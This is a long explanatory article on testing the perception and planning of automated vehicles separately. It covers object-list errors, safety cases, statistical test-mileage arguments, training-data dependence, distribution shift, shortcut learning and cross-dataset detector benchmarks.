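# Testing perception and planning separately when perception is learned from data

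## What does it mean to test perception and planning separately?

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, at least on the roads and in the conditions its makers have chosen. Its software usually separates perception from planning. The perception model, in practice one or more trained neural networks, turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. The planner uses that description to choose the vehicle's path and speed. A controller then converts the chosen path into steering and brake commands. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets control aside as largely well understood, and most of the argument about safety testing concerns perception and planning.

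To test perception and planning separately, engineers score the perception model's description of the surroundings against a record of what was there, without running a planner. They test the planner on descriptions from another source, usually a simulator. They then try to combine the two results into a claim about the whole vehicle. However, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, found no common method for real-world perception tests and no settled answer to how well a vehicle must perceive its surroundings before its behaviour counts as safe.

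### From a stopped car to the brakes

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a car is standing still in its lane, 100 metres ahead. The camera produces an image, the lidar produces a cloud of points, with perhaps a few dozen on the car's rear, and the radar returns an echo that includes a measurement of relative speed. At this stage, none of the raw data is labelled as belonging to a car.

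Next, a detection network takes a frame of sensor data and outputs boxes, each with a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a confidence score. A single frame gives a position but often no reliable speed, so a tracking step links the boxes that belong to the same object across successive frames and estimates its velocity from its change in position. At some stage, the software also merges the results from the different sensors. The output is the object list, which gives the class, position, size and velocity of each detected object. Here it should contain one entry of interest, a car 100 metres ahead in the vehicle's own lane with zero velocity.

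The planner works from that entry. It predicts how each object will move (many designs use a separate module for prediction), rules out paths that would end in a collision, and decides to stop. The controller then applies the brakes. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second needs a steady deceleration of 2 metres per second squared to stop within 100 metres, which is comfortable.

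Hoss and colleagues draw the line between perception and planning at the object list. They count the sensors and their mounting positions as part of perception, along with the software, so the same network with its camera mounted half a metre lower is strictly a different system to test. The object list is only one possible interface. Some perception software outputs a grid of free and occupied space, and some newer systems train one network to do both perception and planning, which may leave no list to inspect.

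Hoss and colleagues sort errors in the list into uncertainty about an object's existence, its state and its class. All of them can happen to the stopped car. If the list omits the car until it is 30 metres away, the vehicle must brake at about 6.7 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop and may be impossible on a wet road. If the tracker gives the car a speed of 15 metres per second, the planner will slow only a little and follow the stopped car as if it were moving. The list can also include a car that does not exist. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out that such a false alarm can force an emergency stop on a clear road, while a missed object can leave the vehicle without proper braking.

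A planner may work exactly as its designers intended in each of these cases. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) note in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* that prediction and planning software normally assumes its input is correct. In one of their simulated drives, a lidar detector misses a vehicle and a collision follows. Testing the planner only with correct object lists would not have produced this collision.

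### The vocabulary of a test

A failure rate needs to be stated with the conditions it applies to. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate. One company's ODD might be dry motorways by day, while another's might be a single city at all hours. The rate at which a system misses stopped cars in the first ODD is a poor guide to the rate in the second.

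Perception tests also need reference data, also called ground truth, to score against. These data are the best available record of what was really there. They may come from people who draw boxes on recorded images by hand, or from a second, better set of sensors that observes the same scene. A misperception is an output that differs from this record. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines the term formally. Let T be the correct mapping from sensor input to description and C the mapping that the perception model actually computes. The model misperceives input x whenever C(x) ≠ T(x). Taken literally, this definition makes a box one centimetre out of place a misperception, so testers have to add tolerances. Nobody has T(x) itself, so testers use the reference data in its place, and a labelling mistake can make a correct output look wrong or hide a real error.

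The definition also does not separate harmful errors from harmless ones. Salay and colleagues observe that missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing the same vehicle far away is harmless. In the example above, at ten frames per second, if perception misses the stopped car in one frame at 100 metres, the vehicle travels two metres before the next frame, but if perception misses it for three seconds in a row, the vehicle travels 60 metres.

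A test can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded data, and its output does not change what it receives next. For example, a new perception model can process an old recording of a drive past the stopped car, and the recording will continue in the same way whether or not the model finds the car. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a road, the vehicle's actions change the data that follow. If the vehicle brakes late, the stopped car is closer in the next frame, and the driver behind may react. Open-loop tests suit perception much better than planning, because a planner's decisions affect only what happens next, and a recording does not change in response to them.

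All this evidence goes into a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2023), an announcement from the body that publishes the UL 4600 safety standard for autonomous products, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. For an automated vehicle, that environment is the ODD. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach as the core of the regulation. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. Manufacturers must also describe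 the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A safety case can rest on tests of the complete vehicle, or it can be a modular safety argument, which derives a claim about the vehicle from separate claims about its components and its environment. Separate testing is worthwhile mainly because it can support a modular argument.

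### Why not simply drive the whole vehicle?

The first reason is the amount of driving required. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, argue that showing a catastrophic failure rate of one per billion hours takes at least a billion hours of testing under conditions representative of real use. If catastrophic failures occur randomly and independently at a rate λ, the probability of seeing none in a test of length T is e^(−λT). A system that exactly met the target would therefore have a probability of e^(−1), or 37 per cent, of completing a billion hours without one. Reducing that probability to 5 per cent requires λT to be about 3, which means three billion hours without a catastrophic failure.

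Koopman and Wagner worked through a milder case in their slides. New York's 13,437 medallion taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes (death or serious injury) in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing that an automated fleet does at least as well would take 308.5 million test miles without a critical crash for 90 per cent confidence, 401.4 million for 95 per cent and 617.1 million for 99 per cent. They call these distances optimistic. The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble the service miles, and one critical crash during the test would increase every figure.

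Estimating a failure rate takes even longer than ruling out a bad one. The research organisation RAND started from the American record for 2013, which was 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles, or roughly one per 100 million miles. It considered a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, RAND found that the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to estimate its failure rate to within 20 per cent of the human one with 95 per cent confidence.

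These figures date from a time when automated fleets were tiny, and part of the argument is now out of date. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove 70,000 miles a year, like the New York taxis, they would cover the 401 million miles in about nine months. Road miles can now begin to support a claim that automated vehicles match human drivers, but those miles come after the vehicles are already in service, and the fleets belong to competing companies with different software. The billion-hour target remains out of reach, since the same 8,000 vehicles would have to drive continuously for 14 years to meet it.

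How much that matters depends on whether one accepts the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from one death per million hours of human driving and require a thousandfold improvement, by analogy with airbags and aircraft. The starting figure is rough, since RAND's numbers imply about one death per three million hours at 30 miles per hour, and the factor of a thousand is a judgement about what society will tolerate. A less demanding target would require proportionally less testing.

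It does not address the second reason, which is that the software changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask what happens when a developer alters one line of the planning software after 30 billion miles of testing. The change may have introduced a new failure, so a purely statistical argument would require driving all those miles again. Perception models change even more readily because, as Salay and colleagues note, developers retrain them whenever they find useful new training samples or conditions shift. A company that improves its software every few weeks would never finish testing the whole vehicle. If the safety case has separate branches for perception and planning, a change to one might require reviewing only that branch again.

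Once a company has recorded and labelled the approach to the stopped car, engineers can easily repeat the perception test by replaying the raw sensor data through every later perception model. This lets them compare the models on identical input, which is impossible in a road test. Mobileye's engineers go further and say that sensing can be validated offline in this way.

Perception and planning also need different kinds of test. Hoss and colleagues point out that sensors interact with the real environment in complex ways that are hard to simulate, so perception needs real data. A planner needs traffic that reacts to it, in far more variations than anyone could stage on a road. A simulator that moves simple objects around a map can provide this at low cost. Hawasly and colleagues, who use such simulators, warn that a basic one leaves out much of the real world's subtlety, including perception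 errors.

Separate testing also helps engineers diagnose why a vehicle behaved as it did. A vehicle may halt behind the stopped car because its perception model detected the car, or because the model happened to report a phantom object in the same place, and the two runs look alike from outside. *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) recommends observation points inside the architecture so that engineers can check that a vehicle passes a test for the right reason. The object list is an obvious place for one.

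A practical drawback of testing perception alone is that there are no crashes to count, so testers must decide beforehand which errors matter and how many are acceptable. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) favours splitting the system to save testing effort, but acknowledges that perception components are generally underspecified.

### The assumption underneath

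Testing perception and planning separately assumes that engineers can measure perception's error rate once and use it in the argument about the vehicle. A learned model's error rate, however, varies with the data. Salay and colleagues describe it as well known that weather, lighting and the shape, colour and size of objects can change perception performance dramatically. Suppose a model misses 1 stopped car in 1,000 by day and 20 in 1,000 by night. On a test set where one recording in twenty was made at night, it misses about 2 in 1,000. In a fleet that meets half its stopped cars at night, the same model misses more than 10 in 1,000. An engineer who knows that darkness matters can measure the two rates separately and weight them to match the fleet's driving, but only for conditions that someone has thought to list and has recorded often enough. The correction also lasts only until the next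 retraining, which may change both rates.

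## Why does a perception model depend so heavily on its training data?

Developers build a perception model by choosing a neural network, collecting images, paying people to draw a labelled box around each object, and running an optimisation that adjusts the network's weights (often tens of millions of numbers) until its outputs closely match the labels. How the model handles a dark image therefore depends on those examples and on the details of the optimisation, and there is no written rule for darkness that a reviewer could find and correct. Darkness makes detection harder for any camera system, but a model that misses far more stopped cars at night than by day has often also been trained on few night-time images.

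### Labels in place of a specification

Safety engineers normally start with a written specification of what a component must do, then check the component against it. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, assumes such a specification exists. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that a learned component violates this assumption, and asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian could be.

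*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers a dictionary definition of "pedestrian", "a person going on foot". Taken literally, this excludes someone in a wheelchair, whom the vehicle must also avoid. The white paper suggests using "person" instead, which is closer to the intent but doesn't specify whether the model should report a passenger inside a parked car or a face on a poster.

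Wording the specification better would not solve the problem, because the model receives pixels. If the specification required a pedestrian to have a head above a torso, somebody would have to define "head" and "torso" in terms of pixels, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that nobody can fully specify such concepts either. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof (2024) points out that an annex to this standard also states that developers mainly use machine learning when a full specification is impossible.

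The labelled examples take the place of a complete specification. Koopman and Wagner describe training data as the de facto requirements of a learned system, and *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) uses the term "implicit specification". Engineers can still write partial requirements. For a pedestrian detector, Gauerhof and two co-authors propose a maximum number of missed pedestrians per 1,000 frames, among other limits. That requirement is precise in form, but checking it still depends on labels, because someone has to decide who counts as a pedestrian in each frame.

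Gaps in the examples therefore leave gaps in the specification. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from European companies and research institutes for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). One recalled uncertainty about whether annotators should mark a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. Another said that nobody can write labelling guidelines for unknown scenarios. Some gaps are deliberate. *DrivIng* (2026), which presents a driving dataset, left the class "Animal" out of its detection task because there were too few examples, so a detector trained on the remaining eight classes has no correct class for a deer.

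Labelling errors affect the model more directly. In ordinary detection training, any part of an image without a box counts as background, so an unlabelled pedestrian makes the model less likely to report similar pedestrians.

The number of such errors depends on what annotators are expected to mark. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled KITTI, a widely used driving dataset from Germany, and raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348. That 60 per cent increase includes objects in regions that the original annotators had marked "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new annotators largely agreed, the missing labels amounted to 2.4 per cent of the original total. Badly placed boxes added 5.5 per cent and wrong classes 1.2 per cent. These stricter figures are the fairer measure of error, and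 they are still large compared with the miss rates that a safety case would need to demonstrate. The team also found that correcting the labels changed the scores of detection models but left their ranking largely the same. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models but not for measuring how often either one fails.

### Why rare cases have little influence

Training searches for the weights that minimise the average loss over the sample,

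(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the difference between them. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, whatever a mistake on it would cost on the road.

Suppose a training set shows a million people, 500 of them in wheelchairs, and at some point in training the model misses 3 per cent of everyone else. Learning to find all the wheelchair users would remove at most 500 misses. Lowering the miss rate for everyone else from 3.0 to 2.9 per cent would remove about 1,000. Where one improvement comes at the expense of the other, training to reduce the average error favours the second.

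The two groups need not compete, since a large network can often fit both. But 500 examples only loosely determine what the model will do with the next wheelchair, perhaps seen from behind or half hidden by a parked van. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that to get a high average score, a model only has to be approximately right on the inputs that make up most of the probability. A test on randomly chosen data has the same weakness. A test of 10,000 people would include about five wheelchair users, and a model that missed all five would lose 0.05 percentage points.

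Developers can collect more examples of rare cases or give them more weight. Gauerhof and her co-authors recommend this for critical situations, even if the data then no longer match how often those situations occur on the road. Like measuring separate miss rates for day and night, this approach covers only cases that someone has thought of. Engineers must also reweight the test results to match real traffic.

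### What can change between the test and the road

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The inputs, the frequency of the classes, or the meaning of the labels can change.

When the inputs shift, the sensor data look different, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same. Fog, a new camera, and a move to a country with larger cars all cause this kind of shift. Such shifts are common because of how companies collect data. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that most datasets capture sunny conditions and that models struggle in rain or at night.

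A shift in class frequency can make a model's reports less reliable even if every object looks the same as before. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of cyclists and mistakes 1 per cent of other objects for cyclists. In a city where one object in ten is a cyclist, about 91 per cent of its cyclist reports are correct. On a suburban road where one in a hundred is, only about 49 per cent are correct, even though the model's error rates are the same. If a planner tuned in the city slows down for every reported cyclist, about half of those slowdowns on the suburban road will be unnecessary.

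The meaning of a label can change without any change in the world. Bike lanes belong to the class "road" in one of the driving datasets nuScenes and SemanticKITTI and to "sidewalk" in the other, according to *ParisLuco3D* (2023). Similarly, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) reports that the annotators of the Argoverse dataset labelled Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while those of nuScenes labelled some of them as trucks. Such differences lower the measured accuracy of a model moved from one dataset to another, even where the places and sensors are similar. More data of the old kind cannot help here, because a model that has learned the first convention perfectly is wrong under the second. (*ParisLuco3D* uses the name "label shift" for this problem. Statisticians usually reserve that name for a change in class frequency.)

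### A bound on the error under shift

Learning theory offers a formula that connects error on the old data to error on the new. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. For every model h in a class of models H (for instance, all the settings of one network's weights),

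ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ.

The terms ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the probabilities that h gives the wrong answer on an input from the old and the new distribution.

The distance d measures how much the disagreement between two models from H can differ between the two distributions. Each pair of models disagrees at some rate on the old data and at some rate on the new, and d is twice the largest gap between those rates across all pairs. Measuring it requires no labels, because it depends only on whether two models agree with each other.

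The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old error and new error that any single model in H achieves. The model that achieves it, h*, is the best joint model. If no single model in H can do well on both distributions, λ is large.

When h is wrong on a new input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The error of h on new data is therefore at most the error of h* on new data plus the rate at which they disagree there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than on the old data. On the old data, h and h* disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

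Suppose a pedestrian classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of daytime images. Suppose also that the best joint model is wrong on 1 per cent of daytime images and 2 per cent of night-time images, so λ is 3 per cent. If some pair of models disagrees on 2 per cent of daytime images and 22 per cent of night-time images, and no pair has a larger gap, then ½d is 20 per cent. The classifier's error at night is therefore at most 1 + 20 + 3 = 24 per cent.

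A good test score is not enough because it covers only the first term of the formula. Fog and darkness affect the second term. A change in what the labels mean affects the third, because no model can match two conventions for bike lanes at once.

The bound is a poor source of numbers for a safety case. The distance comes from the worst pair of models, so the bound in the example would still be 24 per cent even if the true night-time error were 3 per cent. Computing the distance exactly is intractable for most classes of models, although Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Calculating λ requires labelled data from the new conditions, and an engineer with enough of that data could measure the error directly.

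Estimating the distance from a finite sample also adds a term to the bound, which grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a modern network, and a million unlabelled images from each distribution, this term is more than 21. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is then uninformative. Reducing the term below 0.1 would take roughly 80 billion images.

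Later theorists have tightened such bounds, with limited success. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found them all vacuous. Combining them with a newer technique that adapts to the data greatly improved the guarantees. However, these results are for classification, and a detector must also place bounding boxes around objects.

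### Shortcuts

A model may also score well by using a rule its developers did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the team moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the images by position instead of shape.

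Shape and position fitted those training images equally well, so a test with the same arrangement could not have distinguished the two rules. Real data contain the same kind of coincidence. Classifiers that recognise cows on grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger datasets still contain shortcuts, because cows do mostly stand on grass. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets, warns that vague categories and incomplete labels can also lead models to associate irrelevant features with a class.

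van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, found a driving example. They studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance from a single camera image, and found that it ignores the apparent size of known obstacles and relies on their vertical position in the image. On a flat road with a level camera this works, because the point where a car touches the ground appears closer to the horizon the further away the car is. It also lets the network judge the distance of objects that were absent from its training data. But it needs a strong edge where the object meets the ground, and it only partly corrects for changes in the camera's pitch.

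A small change in pitch can cause a large error in estimated distance. If a vehicle's camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the wheels of a stopped car 100 metres ahead appear 15 pixels below the horizon. If the vehicle's nose dips by 0.2 degrees as it begins to brake, the image of the car moves up by about 3.5 pixels. A rule that did not correct for pitch would then place the car 130 metres away. A test with only steady driving on level roads would not expose the error.

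### Equal scores, different models

In the star and moon example, one might hope that every network trained on the same data would learn the same shortcut, so that examining one of them would be enough. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this hope can fail. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same error on held-out data, meaning data from the same distribution that the developers set aside before training. (Safety engineers also use the word for an incomplete written specification, which is a different problem.)

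In one experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classification network, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the initial weights. They performed almost identically on ordinary test photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

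These were photographs of everyday things under extreme distortion, so the numbers do not apply to driving. The spread also depended on the distortion, and was only 0.3 points on brightened images. But a larger network, first trained on 300 million images, was more accurate throughout and still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones. Vehicle makers sometimes change cameras, and in a medical experiment by the same team, ten networks that differed only in their random starting point varied more on retinal images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

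Because of underspecification, evidence about how a model behaves under distribution shift applies only to the specific weights tested. Two models with the same architecture, training data and test score may perform differently in fog, and so may a model and a retrained version of it.

### How a hand-written planner differs

Suppose a planner contains the rule that the vehicle must start braking when its distance from a stopped object falls to v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is a comfortable deceleration. If a is 2 metres per second squared, a reviewer can work out that a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second must start braking 225 metres away, even if nobody has tested it at that speed. The reviewer can also see that the formula leaves out reaction time and ask for a correction. A perception network has no comparable rule to read, and Koopman and Wagner describe the weights of such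 networks as commonly inscrutable.

Programmers forget situations when they write planners by hand, just as people do when they collect data. Koopman and Wagner also point out that some planners generate candidate paths at random and choose the best, which makes a vehicle-level test very hard to repeat. But an engineer can examine a planner's written rules for a missing case without first finding an example of it on the road.

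Developers can also train a planner, for instance on recordings of human driving, and it then depends on its data as perception does. Ordinary driving contains few emergency manoeuvres, so they have little influence on the average training error, and the recordings can contain shortcuts. But engineers can usually state what a planner must achieve. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* notes that engineers can typically define the desired properties of learned control in precise mathematical terms, but not those of perception. For example, they can require that a planned path never crosses the predicted position of any object on perception's list, and software can check every path against that requirement, although the check is reliable only if the list is accurate.

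## How far does performance fall when the data change?

Most studies of this question score object detectors by average precision (AP). A detector gives each box it reports a confidence score, and its users discard boxes that score below a threshold they choose. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall, the share of real objects found, and reduces precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

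A box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. For cars, the common threshold is 0.7.

### A detector from Germany in the United States

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) trained a lidar detector called PointRCNN separately on five driving datasets and tested each version on all five. On the easy test cases, which were fully visible cars within 30 metres, the version trained on the American Waymo dataset scored 85.3 per cent on Waymo data, while the version trained on the German KITTI dataset scored 11.9 per cent. On KITTI data, the KITTI version scored 82.5 per cent and the Waymo version 13.1. The loss could be much smaller between two American datasets. On the Lyft dataset from Palo Alto, the Lyft version scored 87.3 per cent and the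 Waymo version 74.5.

KITTI is an unusually narrow training set. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lists it as 1.5 hours of driving in Germany, with no night and no rain. But weather and light turned out to matter less than the size of the cars. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup about five metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about four metres. Lidar points come only from surfaces that face the sensor. When the sensor is directly behind a car, almost no points fall along the car's length, so the network has to fill in a length typical of its training data.

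Small errors in size can make a predicted box fail the overlap test. If the box lies wholly inside the true one and is 12 per cent too small in length, width and height, the IoU is 0.88³, or 0.68. The detector has found the car, but the car is counted as missed and the box as a false alarm.

The team checked this explanation by giving every detected car a box of the correct size, without changing its position on the road or its heading. The score on Waymo of the version trained on KITTI rose from 11.9 to 77.1 per cent, which closed 65 points of the 73-point gap between the two versions. Tests on KITTI also supported the explanation. When the team lowered the required IoU below 0.4, versions trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

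Nobody knows the true size of each car in advance, so the team also tried corrections that a developer could use. They stretched the cars in the German training data, along with their lidar points, by the average difference in size between the two datasets, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This raised the score to 53.3 per cent without any labelled American scenes. A developer could take the average car sizes from vehicle registrations or sales records. Training further on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised the score to 70.9 per cent.

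A cruder correction, adding the average difference to every predicted box, reached only 16.2 per cent. On the Argoverse dataset it reduced the score from 27.7 to 9.0, because the detector had already enlarged its boxes somewhat in response to the larger cars. The successful corrections took little effort, but someone first had to discover that car size was the problem.

Differences between sensors make all these figures harder to interpret. A car in the Waymo data has about ten times as many lidar points as one in nuScenes, which used a single lidar with 32 beams. PointRCNN trained on nuScenes scored 38.2 per cent on Lyft, 49 points below the 87.3 scored by the version trained on Lyft. Comparing the first detector's scores on the two datasets would miss this loss, because it scored only 38.1 on nuScenes, where the sensor was worse. A fair comparison therefore runs two detectors, one trained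 on each dataset, on the same test set. Even then, the lidar used for training may differ from the one used for testing, and *GBlobs* (2025) argues that each lidar configuration samples the scene in its own pattern and biases detectors towards it.

### Cameras that see the road differently

Detectors that use a single camera still lose most of their accuracy when tested on a dataset they were not trained on. In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) trained five detector designs on video from nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft in turn, and tested them on those datasets and on ONCE, a dataset from China. They merged the object classes into vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles so that differences between class lists would not distort the results. Their main measure was the nuScenes detection score, which combines AP with errors in position, size and heading.

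StreamPETR, an existing design, was trained on nuScenes and scored 28.5 per cent there, but averaged 12.1 per cent on the other three datasets. The team's design, built to transfer better, scored 32.9 per cent on nuScenes and averaged 18.6 per cent on the others. Training it on nuScenes instead of Waymo still cut its Waymo score by more than half, from 39.3 to 17.2 per cent.

The team traced part of the loss to the field of view. StreamPETR searches from a fixed set of candidate positions, which it learns from where objects appeared in the training data. The front camera in nuScenes covers 70 degrees and the one in ONCE covers 90. On ONCE, the labelled objects spanned about 92 degrees, but StreamPETR's detections spanned only about 73. A vehicle with the wider camera would therefore miss objects near both edges of the image, even though the camera captured them clearly. The new design takes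 its candidate positions from each image instead, and its detections spanned 99 degrees.

A change in focal length causes a different error. Waymo's front camera has a focal length of 2,059 pixels and that of nuScenes has 1,266, so a car 50 metres away in a Waymo image looks as large as one 31 metres away in a nuScenes image. A network that had learned from nuScenes to convert image size directly into distance would therefore place the Waymo car about 19 metres too close. Kotb and colleagues had their network predict distance divided by focal length, then multiplied the prediction by the camera's actual focal length. Without that step, the average score on unfamiliar datasets fell from 18.6 to 14.8.

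These scores are low even on familiar data, partly because judging distance from one camera is hard. The four older designs were also built for several cameras, and all five used ResNet-50, a small network by current standards. The results are weak evidence of the absolute accuracy of a commercial vehicle with many sensors, but they show that the problem persisted in current designs six years after the PointRCNN experiment.

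The camera's mounting height also matters. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) took detectors trained on nuScenes, where the camera is 1.51 metres above the ground, and tested them on CODa, a robotics dataset where it is at 0.75 metres. Accuracy was very low, even for a method designed to cope with changes in height. Halving the camera's height would make a network that relied on an object's vertical position in the image, as MonoDepth did, place everything about twice as far away as it was. CODa's surroundings also differ from those in nuScenes, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from height alone.

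Developers can recover much of the loss if they have images from the new setting. *MonoCT* (2025) adapted a single-camera detector from Lyft to KITTI using about 39,500 unlabelled KITTI images. In bird's-eye view, which ignores height, the adapted detector scored at least 83 per cent as high as one trained on labelled KITTI data.

### Simulated faults

A move to another country changes the cars, the sensors and the weather together, so a drop in score cannot be traced to any one of them. Datasets recorded in bad weather have the same problem because they usually come from different cities and vehicles than the training data, as Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They instead added simulated corruptions to ordinary recordings. They designed 27 types, including snow, sensor noise, deformed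 objects and misaligned sensors, each at five levels of severity, and tested 24 detectors. A drop in score can then be attributed to a specific corruption, provided that the simulation is realistic.

*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a camera detector, a lidar detector and its own detector, RoboDistill, which uses both sensors, on this benchmark. The table gives AP on nuScenes, averaged over the object classes and the five levels of severity.

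| Condition | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | RoboDistill (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 41.7 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 68.6 |

Simulated snow removed 86 per cent of the camera detector's score and 6 per cent of the lidar detector's. Fog was the worst of the four weather conditions for lidar. The worst fault overall was an error in correcting for the vehicle's movement. A lidar typically takes about a tenth of a second to complete each scan, and software corrects the points for the vehicle's movement during that time. When the benchmark added small errors to this correction, CenterPoint's score fell from 59.3 to 11.0. Dong and colleagues likewise found that motion-related faults did the most damage across the detectors they tested.

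RoboDistill was trained on the same types of fault that appear in the test, which helps explain its steady scores in the table. Its image network began as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which its makers trained on more than 11 million general images. Song and colleagues then trained it further on driving images to which they had added these faults. The extra training raised the system's score in simulated rain on KITTI from 56.8 to 86.8 per cent, close to the 88.1 per cent it reached on the original recordings. The experiment is good evidence that preparing a model for known faults works, but it does not show how the model would handle a fault missing from its training.

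Other attempts to prepare models for changed data helped less. Dong and colleagues found that general methods of varying the training data improved robustness only a little. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that training lidar detectors on clean and corrupted scans in order of difficulty raised AP on corrupted data by an average of 4.0 points.

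Using several sensors helps in many of these tests, but it also adds ways to fail that a single sensor doesn't have, because camera and lidar data must line up in space and time. RoboFusion, an earlier fused detector, scored 69.9 on the original nuScenes recordings, 58.5 when the sensors were misaligned, and 40.9 when data from one sensor arrived late. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five fused detectors against ten kinds of fault and found that robustness depended on both the fault and the method of fusion.

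Sensors also differ in how well they can make up for each other's failures. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that detectors of that time that combined lidar and camera data tolerated damaged images better than damaged lidar data, and could fail completely when the lidar malfunctioned. *RAF* (2026) added a camera to existing detectors that combined lidar with radar. This improved accuracy in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or even reduced accuracy. A safety case that counts three sensors as three independent chances to detect an object would need separate evidence that they are independent.

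### Real snow

Dong and colleagues report that detectors' scores in simulated weather agree with their scores in real bad weather. But real snow can have effects that a simulator of falling flakes leaves out. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five lidar detectors trained only on clear-weather KITTI data. They used winter recordings from Michigan, in which snowflakes produced up to 28 per cent of the lidar points. The detectors were more accurate on recordings with heavier snowfall. A second dataset, from Canada, showed the same trend less steadily.

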